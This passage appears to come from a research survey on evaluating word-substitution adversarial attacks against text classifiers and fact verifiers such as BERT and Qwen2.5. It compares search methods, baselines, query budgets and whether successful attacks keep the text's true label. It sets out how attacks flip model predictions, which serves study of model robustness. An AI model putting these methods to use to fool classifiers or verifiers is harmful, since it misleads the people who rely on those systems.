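SSET's high success rates are more useful for comparing search methods than for measuring how robust BERT is. SSET has no similarity limit or perturbation cap, so an attack can replace "good" with "bad" and count the new label as a success. For SSET, the paper reports that TextFooler changes an average of 27.8 words on AG News. But the MR figure is 20.6, about the length of an average MR sentence, so both figures are presumably percentages. If so, a 10% cap would reject many of the successful attacks.

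### What if the search space is the contribution?

TextAttack's *Benchmarking Search Algorithms for Generating NLP Adversarial Examples* repeats the library's advice against comparing its ready-made attacks, or "recipes", in their original settings. The library lets researchers replace one part of an attack and keep the others, so they can test the search method, the substitutes and the constraints separately.

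One objection is that some attacks are mainly new search spaces. BAE's main idea is to get substitutes from BERT. If researchers run it in SSIP, its substitutes come from HowNet instead, and it becomes an ordinary ranking attack. CLARE, another attack based on a masked language model, can also insert words and merge neighboring ones, so a space that allows only one-for-one swaps would exclude much of what makes it different.

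Researchers have good reason to run more than one kind of test. They can compare search methods by giving every attack the same substitutes and constraints, and compare sources of substitutes by keeping the search method fixed, as Zhan and colleagues did. They can also compare complete attacks, each with its own substitutes, as long as the query budget and the rules for accepting an altered text are the same. This last comparison shows which complete attack is better under those rules, but the winner's search method may be no better than its rivals'.

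If a paper introduces both a new source of substitutes and a new search method, it can separate their effects with four runs, testing each search method with both the old and new sources. Morris and colleagues used this design to compare TextFooler and the genetic attack, with two sets of limits instead of two sources. Without the two runs that pair an old component with a new one, a reader can't tell which change helped, or whether the new search method works only with the new substitutes.

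### Do papers from 2025 and 2026 use a common space?

Papers still differ in whether they let every attack choose from the same set of changes. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) is a good example of a controlled comparison. It tests different ways of choosing which word to replace. Every attack then tries the word's WordNet synonyms, starting with the most similar, until the classifier makes a mistake or the synonyms run out. The attacks also use the same 1,000 texts from each dataset, so differences in their results should come mainly from how they choose words.

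The Q-FAKER experiments are much less controlled. Na and colleagues ran all the rival attacks with the same random seed "for a fair comparison". A fixed seed makes a run easier to repeat but doesn't give the attacks the same choices. Four of the rivals, TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and a particle swarm attack, normally take substitutes from four different sources. Another rival changed characters, and Q-FAKER rewrote the second half of each text. The results can at most show which complete attack worked best under those conditions.

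PivotAttack chooses substitutes for each word from its 50 nearest neighbors in counter-fitted embeddings. VIWHard gets its substitutes from a masked language model, and Liang and colleagues don't mention giving the two attacks the same candidate substitutes. On MR with BERT as the victim, PivotAttack's published success rate is 47.5% and VIWHard's is 36.3%. Some of that gap may come from the difference in substitutes rather than from how PivotAttack finds important words.

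Guo and colleagues come closer to a common set of changes in their LBA experiments. All five hard-label attacks start with the same procedure, which uses only synonyms of the same part of speech. The paper doesn't state whether all five kept the same synonym lists after that. The two soft-label attacks have less in common with these five, since TextBugger can change characters and TextFooler has its own similarity limits.

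Chen and colleagues compare complete attacks, applying the same cap, similarity floor and query budget to every result, but the attacks get their substitutes from different sources. Comparing complete attacks suits their aim of finding attacks that work well together, but leaves the reason for OASIS's success uncertain. They attribute that success to the different paths the attacks take through the search space. OASIS also has more substitutes to choose from than some of its rivals, because it runs HQAAttack, which uses synonyms, and then VIWHard, which uses a masked language model. If only a word from the language model can flip a text's predicted label, VIWHard may succeed where no synonym-based search could.

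However, combining two sources isn't enough. The sequence that Chen and colleagues chose by success rate alone also included VIWHard and HQAAttack, but it flipped fewer than half as many labels on Yahoo as the full method did. Rerunning OASIS with the same synonym lists for all three attacks would show how much of its advantage depends on the extra substitutes.

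## Which baselines make a comparison informative?

Readers usually judge a new attack by how far it beats its rivals, or baselines. A large lead means little if the rivals are weak, or if they are good attacks running under conditions that don't suit them. A useful set of baselines passes four tests:

- Every attack gets the same information from the victim model.
- The set includes the strongest known rival.
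- The rivals' settings suit the query budget.
- The set includes a trivial control, such as an attack that picks words at random.

### Nine hard-label attacks

The PivotAttack, LBA and OASIS papers draw their single hard-label rivals from nine attacks. Seven of these work outside-in:

- HLBB, also called HLA, is the genetic attack of Maheshwary and colleagues. It keeps 30 versions of a text for up to 100 rounds and has no query limit.
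- TextHoaxer, which Ye, Miao and colleagues (2022), in *TextHoaxer*, designed for tight budgets, treats the edits as shifts in word-vector space. It adjusts the shifts to raise similarity and reduce the number of changed words.
- LeapAttack, from Ye, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *LeapAttack*, also searches word-vector space. It estimates a promising direction from random samples, then picks real words that fit it.
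- TextHacker keeps a table of word weights. As the algorithm in *TextHacker* (2022) sets out, it updates the weights after each edit and uses them to choose later edits.
- SSPAttack restores unnecessary changes, then looks for synonyms closer to the original words. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *SSPAttack*, tested it with 100 to 1,000 queries.
- HQA-Attack, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *HQA-Attack*, recalculates which word to restore next after every restoration. It then samples a few synonyms to estimate which replacements would be more similar. Its main tests allow 1,000 queries.
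- HyGloadAttack combines a search in word-vector space with direct word exchanges, according to Liang and colleagues. Its random starts are meant to stop it getting stuck.

The other two attacks, LimeAttack and VIWHard, identify important words first. LimeAttack was built for budgets of around 100 queries. VIWHard trains a separate model to find the important words without querying the victim model.

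| Attack | PivotAttack paper | LBA paper | OASIS paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLBB | Yes | Yes | No |
| TextHoaxer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LeapAttack | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TextHacker | Yes | No | Yes |
| SSPAttack | No | No | Yes |
| HQA-Attack | No | Yes | Yes |
| LimeAttack | Yes | No | Yes |
| HyGloadAttack | Yes | No | No |
| VIWHard | Yes | No | Yes |

Only TextHoaxer and LeapAttack, both from 2022, appear in all three papers.

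### Do all the attacks see the same outputs?

Soft-label attacks can be useful baselines for hard-label attacks, which work without the model's confidence scores. Under otherwise equal rules, a hard-label attack that outperforms a soft-label one has done so with less information, while one that does worse may have been limited by the missing scores.

Guo and colleagues include TextFooler and TextBugger on these terms and give both access to the model's scores. On Yelp with 600 queries, LBA flips more of BERT's labels than TextFooler does and changes fewer words (6.6% against 8.3%). The comparison is slightly unequal because TextFooler applies its own similarity limits.

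In the SSPAttack experiments, Liu and colleagues report the same after-attack accuracy for TextFooler, a soft-label attack, as for the hard-label attacks (1.0% for BERT on MR). They explain that the random start determines this figure for every attack, but TextFooler normally has no random start. In Maheshwary and colleagues' experiments, it left BERT with an accuracy of 11.5% on MR. The SSPAttack paper therefore probably used a modified TextFooler, and beating that version is little evidence that SSPAttack would beat the original.

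In OASIS, Chen and colleagues describe all their baselines as hard-label attacks, but one baseline combines two attacks, running TextFooler on the texts the first fails to flip. They don't explain how TextFooler ranked words without confidence scores.

### Is the strongest rival there?

Chen and colleagues tested seven single attacks on five victim models and four datasets, with 1,000 queries per text. HQA-Attack had the highest success rate in 12 of the 20 combinations and tied with LeapAttack in another. Liang and colleagues left HQA-Attack out of the PivotAttack experiments.

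This omission may make PivotAttack look better than it is, depending on how well HQA-Attack performs with 100 queries. The evidence on that is mixed. Liu and colleagues found that HQA-Attack produced better texts than TextHoaxer and LeapAttack at every budget from 100 to 1,000 queries. But in Guo and colleagues' Yelp results, HQA-Attack changed more words than TextHoaxer at 200, 400 and 600 queries.

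HQA-Attack may not suit small query budgets on long texts. In Liu and colleagues' tests against WordCNN, the random start changed 38.6% of the words in Yelp reviews, or about 59 words in a 152-word review. Trying to restore the original words one at a time takes at least 59 queries and could take as many as 1,770 (59 + 58 + … + 1). A budget of 100 queries might run out before the attack starts looking for better synonyms.

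The strongest baseline also depends on the victim model. Against zero-shot Qwen2.5, LimeAttack has the highest success rate of the single attacks on all four datasets. On SST-2 it flips 47.2% of the labels, compared with 18.5% for HQA-Attack. A set of baselines should therefore include at least one strong attack of each kind.

Chen and colleagues also left gaps in the OASIS comparison by testing neither HyGloadAttack nor PivotAttack. HyGloadAttack was a strong baseline in the PivotAttack experiments, where it tied with PivotAttack against BERT on Yelp (9.7%) and beat it on Amazon (16.3% against 15.5%). Without results for PivotAttack, the group's previous attack, readers can't tell whether OASIS beats it or would improve by including it.

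### Do the rivals' settings suit the budget?

With a limit of 100 queries, far fewer than it was designed for, HLBB may never reach the genetic algorithm that is supposed to make it effective. It first has to create a set of versions of the text, which involves trying to improve each changed word. For each one, it tries the original word and then every synonym, which takes up to 51 queries. Even if only two changed words are left, this could take 102 queries, although the part-of-speech filter often shortens the synonym lists.

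HLBB's published results are consistent with this. Maheshwary and colleagues report that it changed 6.4% of the words on Yelp with BERT as the victim and no query limit. Liu and colleagues report 10.4% with 1,000 queries. Part of the difference may be because the original experiments removed texts with more than 25% of their words changed.

A competing attack's results can vary greatly between papers, even at the same query budget. The table gives the share of words changed on IMDB, with BERT as the victim model and a budget of 1,000 queries per text.

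| Attack | Liu and colleagues (HQA-Attack paper) | Guo and colleagues (LBA paper) |
|---|---|---|
| HLBB | 5.6% | 18.8% |
| TextHoaxer | 5.2% | 8.8% |
| LeapAttack | 5.0% | 9.3% |
| HQA-Attack | 3.6% | 10.1% |
| LBA | Not tested | 3.7% |

Of four attacks compared in both papers, HQA-Attack changes the fewest words in its own paper but ranks third in the LBA paper. LBA beats it by 6.5 points there, but LBA's result is almost the same as the one originally reported for HQA-Attack.

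The two papers used different BERT classifiers, and Guo and colleagues' was probably harder to fool. On IMDB, the random start flipped 93.3% of its labels, while the accuracy of Liu and colleagues' classifier fell to 0.1%. That could explain why all four attacks changed more words against Guo and colleagues' classifier, but it is less clear why HQA-Attack's figure nearly tripled while TextHoaxer's rose by about 70%.

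Researchers could reduce this uncertainty by checking that each rival attack roughly reproduces its published result under its original conditions before they switch to the new victim or budget. They should also tune the rivals as much as they tune the new attack. Guo and colleagues tested different weights for LBA's quality score, but they don't describe any similar tuning of the rivals in their main text.

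### How well does a random attack do?

A trivial control replaces the supposedly clever part of an attack with a random choice and keeps everything else the same. If the success rate barely falls, that part isn't contributing much.

Yoo and colleagues included such a control, a random word order, in their comparison of search methods. The table compares it with ranking words by replacing each in turn with an unknown-word marker. The victim model is BERT, there is no query limit, and the brackets show average queries per successful attack.

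| Substitutes and dataset | Random order | Ranked order |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, Yelp | 29.9% (61) | 33.2% (187) |
| GloVe, MR | 17.6% (12) | 17.8% (28) |
| HowNet, Yelp | 72.3% (279) | 92.3% (344) |
| HowNet, MR | 48.8% (49) | 53.6% (58) |
| WordNet, Yelp | 53.9% (118) | 55.3% (232) |
| WordNet, MR | 53.4% (24) | 55.6% (40) |

On Yelp with GloVe substitutes, random order achieves 90% of the ranked method's success rate with about a third of the queries. A paper that reported only the ranked method's 33.2% success rate would overstate the benefit of ranking. But with HowNet substitutes, ranking adds 20 points to the success rate on Yelp.

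Ranking also improves the altered texts by reducing the number of words changed. When both used GloVe substitutes, random order changed 8.2% of the words and ranked order changed 6.5% in the Yelp reviews that every method flipped. A cap on changed words would therefore probably hurt random order more.

A control can also show that a method makes an attack less successful. On SNLI with HowNet substitutes, ranking words by the victim's gradients gives a success rate of 68.4%, while random order gives 82.6%, even though the gradient method uses far more information about the victim. Without the control, 68.4% might have seemed respectable.

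A suitable control for an outside-in attack keeps the random start and the restoration of original words but chooses the remaining synonyms at random. Liu and colleagues tested this version of HQA-Attack against WordCNN. The table gives the similarity scores, in percent, and the best score among HLBB, TextHoaxer and LeapAttack.

| Dataset | Best rival | HQA-Attack with random synonyms | Full HQA-Attack |
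|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 68.6 | 74.2 | 75.1 |
| AG News | 73.9 | 79.3 | 82.7 |
| Yahoo | 74.8 | 79.7 | 82.4 |
| Yelp | 81.3 | 85.2 | 87.8 |
| IMDB | 89.7 | 92.2 | 93.1 |

The control version, which uses random synonyms, beats all three rival attacks on every dataset and accounts for at least 60% of the full attack's lead. This is most likely because it keeps the improved way of restoring words. The search for better synonyms helps too, but less.

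### PivotAttack with randomly chosen words

Liang and colleagues ran a similar control for PivotAttack. They replaced the group of words it searches for with random words and attacked WordLSTM with 100 queries per text.

| | Yelp | MR |
|---|---|---|
| Full PivotAttack | 16.8% | 50.6% |
| PivotAttack with random words | 13.7% | 46.0% |
| Best rival | 14.5% (TextHacker) | 48.3% (LimeAttack) |
| Rivals that the random version beats | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 |

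The search for important words adds 3.1 points on Yelp and 4.6 on MR. Without it, PivotAttack would score below the best competing attack on both datasets but still above most of the others, so something else in the attack or the experiment must give it an advantage over them.

This could be because both versions of PivotAttack use the same source of substitutes, choose among them in the same way and have the same rising cap on changed words. If the losses from random words and those from a fixed cap (2.4 points on Yelp and 3.4 on MR) added up, a version with both changes would score about 11.3% on Yelp and 42.6% on MR, beating three of the seven rivals on Yelp but only one on MR. Nobody has published that test, and the losses may not add up this way.

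The random version may also have had more queries for replacing words. The full attack can use up to 80 of its 100 queries on the search, and the paper doesn't state whether the random version did the same. If it skipped the search, the comparison understates how much better the chosen words are than random ones.

With only 80 queries, PivotAttack's search may not gather much information. It tests each candidate word with five masked versions of the text. Unless the code reuses results between words, 80 queries would cover only 16 words, while testing every word would take 90 queries for an 18-word MR sentence and 665 for a 133-word Yelp review.

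The published settings are also very loose. Each group of words can be scored from 0 to 1 by how often the label stays the same when other words are masked. With the printed values, the search's theoretical guarantee is only a 15% chance of choosing a group that scores within 0.9 of the best one, which almost any group would satisfy. The values could be misprints, but if they are correct, it is less surprising that random words do nearly as well.

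### When the rival is a chain of attacks

A chain of attacks such as OASIS differs from a single attack because it includes some of the attacks it is compared with. It can have a higher success rate without introducing a new search method, and a better single attack could become part of the next chain.

Chen and colleagues compared OASIS with two simpler chains. One combines the three attacks that did best individually on the MR texts used to choose the chain. The other combines three attacks chosen at random. The table gives the success rates against fine-tuned Qwen2.5, with HQA-Attack alone for comparison.

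| Attacks, in order | SST-2 | Yahoo |
|---|---|---|
| OASIS: HQA-Attack, VIWHard, TextHacker | 42.0% | 56.5% |
| Best three: HQA-Attack, TextHoaxer, SSPAttack | 40.1% | 49.5% |
| Random three: SSPAttack, LimeAttack, VIWHard | 34.5% | 42.6% |
| HQA-Attack alone | 37.5% | 55.8% |

On Yahoo, OASIS beats the best-three chain by 7 points but HQA-Attack alone by only 0.7, so the single attack is the stronger baseline here. Across all 20 combinations of victim and dataset, OASIS's lead over the best single attack ranges from 0.3 to 15.8 points, and it is below 2 points in eight of them.

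On Yahoo, the best-three chain scores 6.3 points lower than HQA-Attack alone. It should do at least as well, apart from random variation, because HQA-Attack runs first in the chain, so it should have the full 1,000 queries, and the later attacks can only add successes. The runs probably differed in some unreported way, which makes OASIS's 7-point lead over this chain hard to interpret.

The order of the attacks may also matter, because they share one query budget. The chain that Chen and colleagues chose by success rate alone did badly on Yahoo. It runs VIWHard before HQA-Attack, and VIWHard may use up queries that HQA-Attack needs.

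The random-three chain is a weak control because it is only one of 210 possible chains, and it leaves out HQA-Attack, which three in seven of those chains include. The average of many random chains would be a better guide to what careful selection adds.

A chain of attacks is most useful when the attacker doesn't know which attack suits the victim. Against zero-shot Qwen2.5 on Yahoo, HQA-Attack flips 18.7% of the labels, but the OASIS chain flips 51.5%, probably because VIWHard succeeds on many of the texts where HQA-Attack fails. LimeAttack alone does almost as well, with 49.4%, but an attacker would have to know in advance to choose it.

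OASIS also gets up to three attempts at each text. A control would run HQA-Attack up to three times from different random starts, with the same 1,000 queries in total. If that did nearly as well, most of OASIS's gain would come from the extra attempts rather than from combining different attacks.

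## How many counted successes keep the text's true label?

A flipped prediction shows a mistake by the victim model only if the original label is still right for the new text. In a clear example from Morris and colleagues, a negative review begins "Skip the film". Changing "film" to "films" makes BERT label the review positive, although any reader would still call it negative.

Another negative review calls a film "hardly memorable", and TextFooler changes "hardly" to "just". BERT's label again goes from negative to positive, but this time a reader might agree with the new label. In a third review, TextFooler changes "beautifully articulated portrayals" to "terribly jointed portrayals", and BERT's label goes from positive to negative. The success rate counts all three flips equally.

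A valid success is a flip after which the text still deserves its original label. The share of attacked texts with a valid success is:

*valid success rate = success rate × share of successes that keep their true label*

The second factor depends partly on the task. The sentiment of a one-sentence review can depend on a single word, while a long review usually expresses its opinion several times. A text's topic is even harder to change. For example, most of the words in a question about antivirus software relate to computers.

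Small edits are more likely to change the true label in entailment than in the other two tasks, because changing one noun, such as "ski" to "skating" in the earlier example, can change whether the hypothesis follows from the premise.

### GPT-4o's check on LBA and its rivals

Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the altered texts that BERT misclassified at the smallest query budgets, then counted how often its label matched the dataset's original label. The table gives the results in percent, with the valid success rate calculated using the formula above.

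| Dataset | GPT-4o correct on unmodified texts | Labels kept, range for five hard-label attacks | LBA's success rate | Labels kept by LBA | LBA's valid success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 91.5 | 60.6 to 66.2 | 90.7 | 66.2 | 60.0 |
| AG News | 89.4 | 73.2 to 87.4 | 78.0 | 87.4 | 68.2 |
| Yelp | 98.4 | 92.0 to 94.7 | 97.1 | 94.7 | 92.0 |
| IMDB | 93.3 | 61.0 to 91.9 | 87.3 | 91.9 | 80.2 |

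By success rate, MR and Yelp look about equally easy to attack. By valid success rate, they are 32 points apart.

Attacks on MR probably keep fewer labels because the texts are short, which is a more likely reason than heavier editing. An MR text is a single sentence, so little is left to show the original opinion once the key word has gone. LBA changes only 14% of the words on MR and keeps 66.2% of the labels, while HLA changes 34% of the words in the Yelp reviews it flips, and GPT-4o still gives 92.6% of them their original label.

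On AG News, 87.4% of LBA's texts keep their label, close to the 89.4% of unmodified texts that GPT-4o labels correctly. LBA therefore seems to change the topic of very few texts, even though it replaces one word in seven.

GPT-4o's own mistakes matter on MR too, where it mislabels 8.5% of the unmodified texts. With two labels, a simple correction is possible if the judge makes mistakes equally often on altered texts:

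*true share = (judged share − judge's error) ÷ (1 − 2 × judge's error)*

For LBA on MR, this correction raises the share of kept labels from 66.2% to 69.5% and the valid success rate from 60% to 63%. On Yelp, the valid success rate rises from 92% to 93%. The correction may be too small, since the reviews that are easiest to flip may also be the ambiguous ones GPT-4o misreads most often.

Guo and colleagues also had 10 volunteers label the sentiment of altered texts. They made these texts by applying each of the five attacks, at the middle query budget, to 50 original texts each from MR and IMDB. The table compares how often the volunteers and GPT-4o gave the original label, in percent.

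| Attack | MR, volunteers | MR, GPT-4o | IMDB, volunteers | IMDB, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBA | 70.4 | 66.2 | 90.6 | 91.9 |
| LeapAttack | 67.5 | 65.5 | 86.9 | 88.9 |
| TextHoaxer | 66.0 | 66.1 | 88.6 | 88.8 |
| HQA-Attack | 65.2 | 62.4 | 88.3 | 89.3 |
| HLA | 62.8 | 60.6 | 64.4 | 61.0 |

The two sets of figures are close, although the volunteers judged texts made with a larger budget, which therefore contained fewer changes. LBA's lead over LeapAttack on MR is about one and a half texts in 50. The paper gives no volunteer scores for unmodified texts, so the volunteers' figures can't be corrected for judges' mistakes.

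### When the attack corrects the false claim

Fact verification is closely related to entailment. The victim model, called a verifier, reads a claim and some evidence and decides whether the evidence supports or refutes the claim. An attacker rewrites a false claim so that the verifier no longer refutes it. An easy way to do this is to make the claim true, but then the verifier is right not to refute it.

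In *AtomEval*, Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of the false claim "Danger UXB is a desk." The evidence describes *Danger UXB* as a British television series. GPT-4.1 rewrote the claim as "Danger UXB is a television series", and the verifier stopped refuting it. The ordinary success rate counts this as a successful attack, although the verifier was right not to refute the new claim.

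AtomEval tests whether the original false claim survives the rewrite:

1. A language model splits the original claim into basic facts, each with a subject, a relation, an object and any details that affect its truth, such as dates or the word "only".
2. A separate entailment model checks whether each fact still follows from the rewritten claim. Fixed rules also compare details such as dates and quantities.
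3. The rewrite passes only if every original fact survives.

Under this test, a rewrite may add information but may not lose any. One rewrite described *Danger UXB* as a type of desk that shares its name with a television series. It passed because it still made the false claim that *Danger UXB* is a desk.

Cen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and the smaller model Mistral-7B rewrite 400 false claims in five styles. They attacked two verifiers, based on Gemma-7B and BERT, and for each one counted only the claims it had correctly refuted before the rewrite. The table shows some of the results, in percent. The similarity filter keeps only flipped verdicts where the rewrite has a similarity score of at least 0.65 with the original claim.

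| Rewriting style and model | Verifier | Success rate | After similarity filter | Valid success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omitting details, GPT-4.1 | Gemma-7B | 41.07 | 40.27 | 2.13 |
| Omitting details, Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B | 78.40 | 32.00 | 0.27 |
| Complex rewriting, GPT-4.1 | BERT | 57.10 | 55.29 | 51.66 |
| Complex rewriting, Mistral-7B | BERT | 90.03 | 60.73 | 15.11 |
| Adding details, GPT-4.1 | BERT | 11.18 | 11.18 | 11.18 |

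In the first row, GPT-4.1 fooled the verifier on 154 of 375 claims, but only 8 of those rewrites kept the false claim. The similarity filter removed just 3 of the 154. A minimum similarity of 0.9, as in the OASIS experiments, would probably have removed more.

The fall from 41% to 2% is close to the worst case. In the omission style, the model is instructed to remove or weaken factual details, so invalid rewrites are likely. When GPT-4.1 only added details, every success was valid. These attacks rewrite whole sentences, so the percentages don't apply to word swaps on SNLI or MultiNLI.

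A small follow-up test suggests that invalid successes often fooled the verifier because they had lost the original meaning. Cen and colleagues took 40 of these and had GPT-4.1 restore the missing or altered facts with as few edits as possible. All 40 then passed the validity test, but only 9 still fooled the verifier.

### What people made of altered texts

Earlier studies of word swaps asked people different questions, which partly explains why their results look so different. Morris and colleagues asked whether the changes preserved the meaning. For each attack and dataset, they showed crowd workers the original and altered texts from 100 successful attacks side by side. Ten workers rated each pair from 1 to 5 by how much they agreed that the meaning was preserved.

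The average rating was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for the genetic attack, both below the 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues considered sufficient. Their stricter version of TextFooler scored 3.94 on Yelp, 4.06 on IMDB and 4.18 on MR. They also attacked SNLI and MultiNLI but collected no human ratings for either, so we can't tell from their study how many of the successful entailment attacks were valid.

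Preserving the meaning is usually a stricter requirement than preserving the label. In another of their examples, a film that was a "romantic ride" becomes a "sappy motorbike". The swap ruins the meaning, but "motorbike" by itself isn't a criticism of the film. An edit can also keep the meaning and change the label, as when "why" becomes "wherefore" and the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's.

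Adversarial GLUE, a 2021 benchmark that includes sentiment and entailment tasks, applied 14 attack methods and used human annotators to filter the results. Around 90% of the altered texts either changed the meaning or misled the annotators as well. Some of these were merely ambiguous, so the figure doesn't mean that 90% deserved a new label. Still, a benchmark that keeps only texts whose label people can confirm may have few left.

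Two studies asked people to label the text. In *Double Perturbation* (2021), annotators judged the sentiment of sentences before and after a synonym swap, using a sample of only 100 successful attacks. Their judgement stayed the same for 85% of the original sentences and 71% of the sentences that the researchers had constructed so that the swap would fool a model.

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* tested many more texts. Each participant first saw five altered and five original reviews, one at a time and in mixed order, and labeled each one positive or negative. Nobody saw two versions of the same review in this part. All the altered texts had fooled DistilBERT, and none was longer than 50 words.

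The participants gave the expected label to 71.9% of the altered texts and 88.8% of the originals. People therefore disagree with the dataset's label fairly often even on unaltered texts. After the correction used above for GPT-4o, the estimated share of altered texts that kept their true label is about 78%.

The results varied greatly between attacks, and the source of substitute words seems to matter a good deal.

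| Source of substitutes | Share of altered texts given the original label |
|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors | Improved genetic 87.5%, Kuleshov 86.8%, TextFooler 85.9%, faster genetic 84.2% |
| WordNet | PWWS 74.8% |
| HowNet | Particle swarm 63.5% |
| Masked language models | BERT-Attack 71.1%, BAE 55.4%, CLARE 55.4% |

For the four attacks that use counter-fitted vectors, the rate at which texts keep their true label is not significantly different from the rate for unmodified texts. For BAE and CLARE, it is close to the 50% that random guessing would give, probably because their masked language models can suggest antonyms, which counter-fitted vectors are designed to avoid.

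The workers in Morris and colleagues' study doubted that TextFooler preserved meaning, but most of its successes on short reviews seem to keep the review's sentiment. The stricter limits that cut its success rate on MR from 86.6% to 10.6% therefore probably rejected many valid successes along with the invalid ones.

The same study found no correlation between the share of changed words and how often people gave the original label, so a perturbation cap may do little to preserve the true label. One badly chosen word can reverse the sentiment of a short review and still fit under a 10% cap.

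### How many of the synonyms are synonyms?

Chiang and Lee looked for the cause in the substitutes, using automatic checks rather than human judges. They took 4,140 AG News texts that PWWS had altered to fool BERT and used software to work out the sense in which each replaced word had appeared. They then checked whether WordNet lists the replacement as a synonym for that sense.

Of the 26,600 replacements, 20.2% were synonyms in the right sense, 75.4% were synonyms in a different sense, and about 3.8% were other forms of the same word. For "recommend" in "I highly recommend it", WordNet offers "commend", which is acceptable, and "urge", which belongs to another sense.

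Other sources did worse by this standard. A word's 30 nearest neighbors in counter-fitted vectors included, on average, 0.22 synonyms for the right sense of the word and 1.01 for another sense. For BERT's top 30 suggestions for a masked word, the averages were 0.08 and 0.36, respectively. BERT also occasionally suggested an antonym, which the counter-fitted vectors never did.

These numbers don't mean that 80% of PWWS's successes are invalid. WordNet leaves out many reasonable replacements, and the software sometimes picks the wrong sense of a word. The reader study also suggests that a poor synonym can leave the label intact. In that study, PWWS kept the sentiment in about three quarters of the texts, and the attacks with counter-fitted vectors kept it in even more, though few of their candidates are true synonyms.

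Chiang and Lee also found a weakness in the stricter limits of Morris and colleagues. Different forms of the same word score higher on word similarity than true synonyms do, so a high threshold favors swaps such as "recommend" to "recommends". The grammar checker missed most such errors in a test, reporting only 0.97 per text when Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs into the wrong form. The stricter attack's successes may therefore keep their labels but be ungrammatical.

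### Accepted edits that read badly

Chen and colleagues print several altered movie reviews that fooled DistilBERT and met both of OASIS's limits on edits. One now begins "smoothly speaking", and another begins "warmly found in its ability to spoof".

A third begins "coldly are now two signs", where the original first word was probably "there". The rest of the review still says that the director's debut used up all he had to give, so the true label remains negative. The attack seems to be a valid success, even though nobody would write that sentence.

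Two earlier attacks in the OASIS sequence had produced the same review, one starting with "harshly" and the other with "roughly", and both failed the limits. The version that passed differs only in starting with "coldly", so the cap on changed words can't have separated them. The "coldly" version must have met the similarity floor while the other two fell below it, although all three are equally ungrammatical.

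A valid success of this kind still shows that DistilBERT's label depends on a word that should not matter, but it is weaker evidence of how the classifier would handle reviews people actually write. Researchers who care about ordinary use need to ask judges separately about the label and about whether the text reads naturally.

### Should people or models do the judging?

A language model can label every altered text at low cost, while Guo and colleagues' volunteers covered only 50 originals per dataset. A model judge's main weakness is that the attack may fool it too. In the same paper, attacks aimed at GPT-4o flipped its label on 71.7% of the MR texts and 50.7% of the Yelp texts. When GPT-4o disagrees with the original label, the edit may have changed the correct label or fooled GPT-4o as it fooled BERT.

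The texts that GPT-4o judged were made to fool BERT, which lowers this risk but doesn't remove it. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) raises a related concern, that models may have seen few texts as abnormal as these in training. GPT-4o closely matched the volunteers on MR and IMDB, which is the best evidence that neither problem badly distorted the LBA results. Nobody has published a similar check for the LBA figures on Yelp and AG News.

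People also make mistakes, especially on vague questions. When ten workers rated the same pair of texts for Morris and colleagues, only about five on average chose the most common of the five answers. Morris and colleagues also warn that people call two texts "similar" when the texts share most of their words, even if the meaning has changed, so they asked about meaning directly.

How a model judges rewrites can matter as much as which model is used. Cen and colleagues compared AtomEval, which splits each claim into facts, with two expert annotators on 400 rewrites. AtomEval agreed with the annotators on 87.5% of the rewrites. A version that judged each rewrite as a whole agreed on 69.5% and accepted many more invalid rewrites.

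Even the full test tends to accept too many rewrites. Its published precision and recall imply that it accepted 210 of the 400 rewrites, including 40 that the annotators considered invalid, and rejected only 10 that they considered valid. AtomEval's valid success rates may therefore still be somewhat too high.

A sensible compromise is to have a model label all the texts and people label a random sample, with unmodified texts mixed in. The unmodified texts show each judge's error rate, and a score such as 66% is hard to interpret without it.

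### Do invalid successes affect every attack equally?

Invalid successes may not matter much to someone who only wants to rank attacks. If a third of every attack's successes are invalid, removing them leaves the order unchanged.

The LBA figures for Yelp support this. For each of the five attacks, GPT-4o gives the original label to between 92.0% and 94.7% of the altered texts. The range on MR is also narrow, at less than six points.

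On AG News, however, LBA keeps 87.4% of the true labels and HQA-Attack keeps 73.2%. Both flip 78.0% of BERT's labels, but LBA's valid success rate is 68% and HQA-Attack's is 57%. On IMDB, HLA keeps only 61.0% of the true labels, while the other four attacks keep between 88.8% and 91.9%. HLA's published percentages on IMDB match whole-number counts out of 59, so GPT-4o may have judged as few as 59 of its texts. The volunteers found nearly the same gap, so it is less likely to be due to sampling.

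The reply is even weaker when attacks draw their substitutes from different sources. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, TextFooler flipped 71.8% of the MR texts and BAE flipped 61.3%, each in its original search space. If the flipped texts kept their true labels as often as in the reader study, the valid success rates would be about 62% for TextFooler and 34% for BAE, and TextFooler's lead would grow from 10 points to 28. This is a rough estimate, because the two studies attacked different victim models and the reader study balanced lightly and heavily edited texts.

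Counting only valid successes can also reverse a ranking. Against the BERT verifier, Mistral-7B's complex rewrites have a higher raw success rate than GPT-4.1's (90% versus 57%) but a lower valid success rate (15% versus 52%).

Removing invalid successes would change comparisons between datasets even if every attack lost the same share of its successes on a given dataset. At the smallest budgets, all five attacks flip about 91% of the MR texts and 97% of the Yelp texts, a gap of 6 points. After removing the successes that GPT-4o labels invalid, the gap is 30 to 35 points for each attack.

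## Why is the same attack easier on some tasks than on others?

With 100 queries per text, PivotAttack has a success rate of 9.7% against BERT on Yelp and 54.8% on MultiNLI's mismatched test set. The table shows the success rates, in percent, that Liang and colleagues report for BERT. The last column excludes the mistakes BERT seems to have made before the attack.

| Dataset | Average words | Classes | Published rate | Corrected rate |
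|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 133 | 2 | 9.7 | 6.4 |
| Amazon | 79 | 2 | 15.5 | 10.3 |
| SNLI | 20 | 3 | 25.8 | 16.7 |
| SST-2 | Over 10 (filtered) | 2 | 30.6 | 29.6 |
| Yahoo | 151 | 10 | 39.7 | 23.8 |
| MR | 18 | 2 | 47.5 | 38.2 |
| MultiNLI, matched | 11 | 3 | 47.7 | 38.5 |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 11 | 3 | 54.8 | 45.0 |

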